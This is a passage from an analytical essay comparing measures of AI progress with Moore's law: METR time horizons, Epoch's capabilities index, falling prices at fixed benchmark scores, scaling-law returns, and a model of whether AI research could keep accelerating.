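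The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. One of the measure's main authors warned in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision, and METR (2026) later found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope.

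An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if the people who attempted the longest tasks were also the most skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improves steadily will move through the easier range quickly, so part of the growth up to early 2025 may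 be due to the tasks used. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because the best models had already passed that range.

### Work that is hard to score

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, while most work is messier. METR compares a two-hour task in its suite to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. It expects time horizons in other fields to differ by several powers of ten.

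The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models were improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier had been clearly below it. These ratings have no natural zero, so they can't yield a doubling time to compare with the one for software.

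Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The task lengths projected from METR's trend, at 80 percent reliability, were 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. A constant gap would be compatible with a 3.6-month doubling on real work, starting from a much lower point. But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, the task length OpenAI measured internally grew far more slowly than projected. If that continues, the doubling time is longer for real research work than for METR's tasks, but four months at one company is too short to tell.

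### An index without a zero

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the method by which Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many tests into one scale in 2025. It gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through models that have scores on both tests. When one test becomes too easy, harder ones extend the scale upwards.

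Epoch AI finds that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against about 6 points a year for other models. Neither rate can be converted into a doubling time, because the equation uses only the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. If a model scores 150 and its successor scores 164 a year later, the score has risen by 9 percent. If 100 is subtracted from every value, the same improvement is a rise from 50 to 64, or 28 percent. At 14 points a year, doubling the first model's score would take nearly eleven years on the first scale and about three and a half on the second. Temperature in Celsius has the same problem, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

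One can still compare speeds. Fourteen points a year is 2.3 times as fast as six, wherever the scale's zero is, as long as a point represents the same amount of progress at the top as at the bottom. The logistic equation relies on this assumption but doesn't test it.

METR relied on this kind of comparison when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's result that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures of ability,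 but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The speed-up may be weaker in other areas.

The index can be converted into effective compute, a quantity that does double. By Ho, Denain and colleagues' figures, the best models gained as much ability each year as a 26-fold increase in compute would have produced with unchanged methods. That means effective compute doubled every 2.5 months, but it is an input, like compute itself.

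### The price of a fixed score

Moore's original argument was about the cost per component, and its closest counterpart in AI is the cost of getting a given level of performance from a finished model. *The Price of Progress* measures this cost for three tests. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens used in a test by the lowest price per token, using archived price lists from April 2024 to October 2025. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but still cost more overall if it writes many more of them.

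The study then fits

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} + \beta_2 t$$

where Y is the score, as a fraction, and t the date in years. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. When the fit included every model, the fall was only about half as large.

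Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and part from sellers cutting their margins. To remove the effect of competition, *The Price of Progress* looks only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers' margins should already be small. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves a gain of about threefold a year, or a halving time of 7.6 months. Tadepalli reports a 90 percent interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

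For customers, the larger figure is the one to compare with Moore's law, because they pay the whole price regardless of why it fell. The threefold figure is an estimate of the contribution of better methods. Even the low end of its interval corresponds to a halving time of about 19 months, so by this measure AI has probably improved faster than a doubling every two years.

The rate at which prices fall varies widely. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the lowest range of scores fell 1.7-fold a year, halving every 16 months, while the price of reaching the highest range fell 31-fold a year, halving about every ten weeks. Prices seem to drop fastest for the newest abilities. SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, had only 21 price points, and the uncertainty is so large that the data are compatible with no progress.

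The best available performance hasn't become cheaper. The cost of running GPQA Diamond on then-current models rose, and for SWE-bench Verified it stayed roughly flat on average, though some models cost thousands of dollars to run. Developers spent the savings, and sometimes more, on larger models and longer reasoning. Under Moore's law, as Intel defines it, chip buyers got more for about the same money, whereas AI customers may have to pay more for this year's best performance, even though last year's now costs much less.

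### How much compute halves the loss

The philosopher Toby Ord has criticized the way AI developers cite scaling laws as good news. The laws are usually drawn as straight lines on logarithmic axes, which makes progress look steady, but the returns they describe are very poor. Garfinkel had argued in 2018 that returns might be low without being able to measure them. With a scaling law one can work them out. In its simplest form, the law is

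$$L = E + K C^{-\kappa}$$

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and K a constant. The excess loss, L − E, halves when compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/κ). The exponent κ is small, so this factor is enormous:

| Exponent κ | Compute needed to halve the excess loss | Time at fivefold growth a year | Time at one doubling every two years |
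|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000-fold | 8.6 years | 40 years |
| 0.063 | 60,000-fold | 6.8 years | 32 years |
| 0.093 | 1,700-fold | 4.6 years | 22 years |

The first exponent is close to the one OpenAI researchers published in 2020, for a law that had no E. The last is the one Gundlach and colleagues measured for a small modern transformer. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses the middle one. Compute has to double about 16 times to halve the excess loss, so by this measure AI progress is slower than Moore's law, even though training compute grows much faster.

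Lu concludes that AI needs something like Moore's law to keep going. In Lu's reading, C stands for the work that a plain version of the model would require, and efficiency is how much of that work a joule of energy delivers. Better chips, shorter number formats and leaner designs all raise efficiency without changing the law. If a developer uses the same amount of energy each year and efficiency doubles b times a year, then after t years total compute has grown by a factor of

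$$1 + \frac{2^{bt} - 1}{b \ln 2}$$

Over ten years with no efficiency gains, compute grows 11-fold and the excess loss falls by 14 percent. If efficiency doubles every two years, the excess loss falls by 25 percent. If it doubles every 16 months, the rate OpenAI found for image recognition, the excess loss falls by 31 percent. The differences are modest because the exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Lu's claim that efficiency doublings are "required" also depends on budgets staying flat. Since 2020, larger budgets have supplied about three quarters of the growth in training compute, so developers could keep reducing the loss by spending more.

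The best answer to Ord is that people care more about the tasks a model can complete than about its loss, and a small fall in loss can matter a great deal if it makes a long task possible. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and any mistake ruins it. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. With a 0.5 percent chance of error, it has an even chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. Ord himself has proposed a model of this kind for METR's data. In it, an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon.

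By a rough calculation, compute growing fivefold a year for six years would cut the excess loss by 46 percent at an exponent of 0.063. Over the six years to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled every 6.4 months, growing about 2,300-fold. Compute alone doesn't account for that increase, because better methods reduced the loss further and post-training lengthened the horizon without doing much to the loss. The step-by-step example is exaggerated too, because models can notice and correct mistakes. Still, the same systems can show very poor returns on one scale and very fast growth on another, and no law connects the scales for tasks in general.

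### Doing more and doing it for less

A longer time horizon means that AI can do new tasks, while a lower price means that it can do familiar ones for less money. Tadepalli separates these two kinds of progress in a model of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed number of chips and researchers. In the model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year students would match one outstanding researcher. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left for people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

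Tadepalli estimates capability by converting time horizons into shares of work. In METR's suite, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). With each doubling of the horizon, AI can therefore do about 60 percent (1 − 2^(−1.31)) of the work that only people could do before.

The model compares both kinds of progress with the growth in research staff, because each new round of progress takes more effort as ideas get harder to find. A return above 1 means that doubling the total research effort to date yields more than enough progress to drive the next doubling. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) and staff by 0.86 (2.4-fold), so the return for efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, counting only the 46 percent of horizon growth that Tadepalli attributes to software rather than extra compute. Both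 returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. They did in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

The capability estimate is the less reliable one in some ways. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, but GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks near its horizon and always succeeded on another third. It also assumes that real AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's suite. The estimate leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress however capable the AI becomes.

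Tadepalli used a doubling time of 4.3 months for the horizon. Using the 3.6 months that METR reported a few weeks later would raise the return for capability from 3.45 to about 4.1 but leave the return for efficiency at 1.07. In the simulations, knowing exactly how fast the horizon grows would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45 percent.
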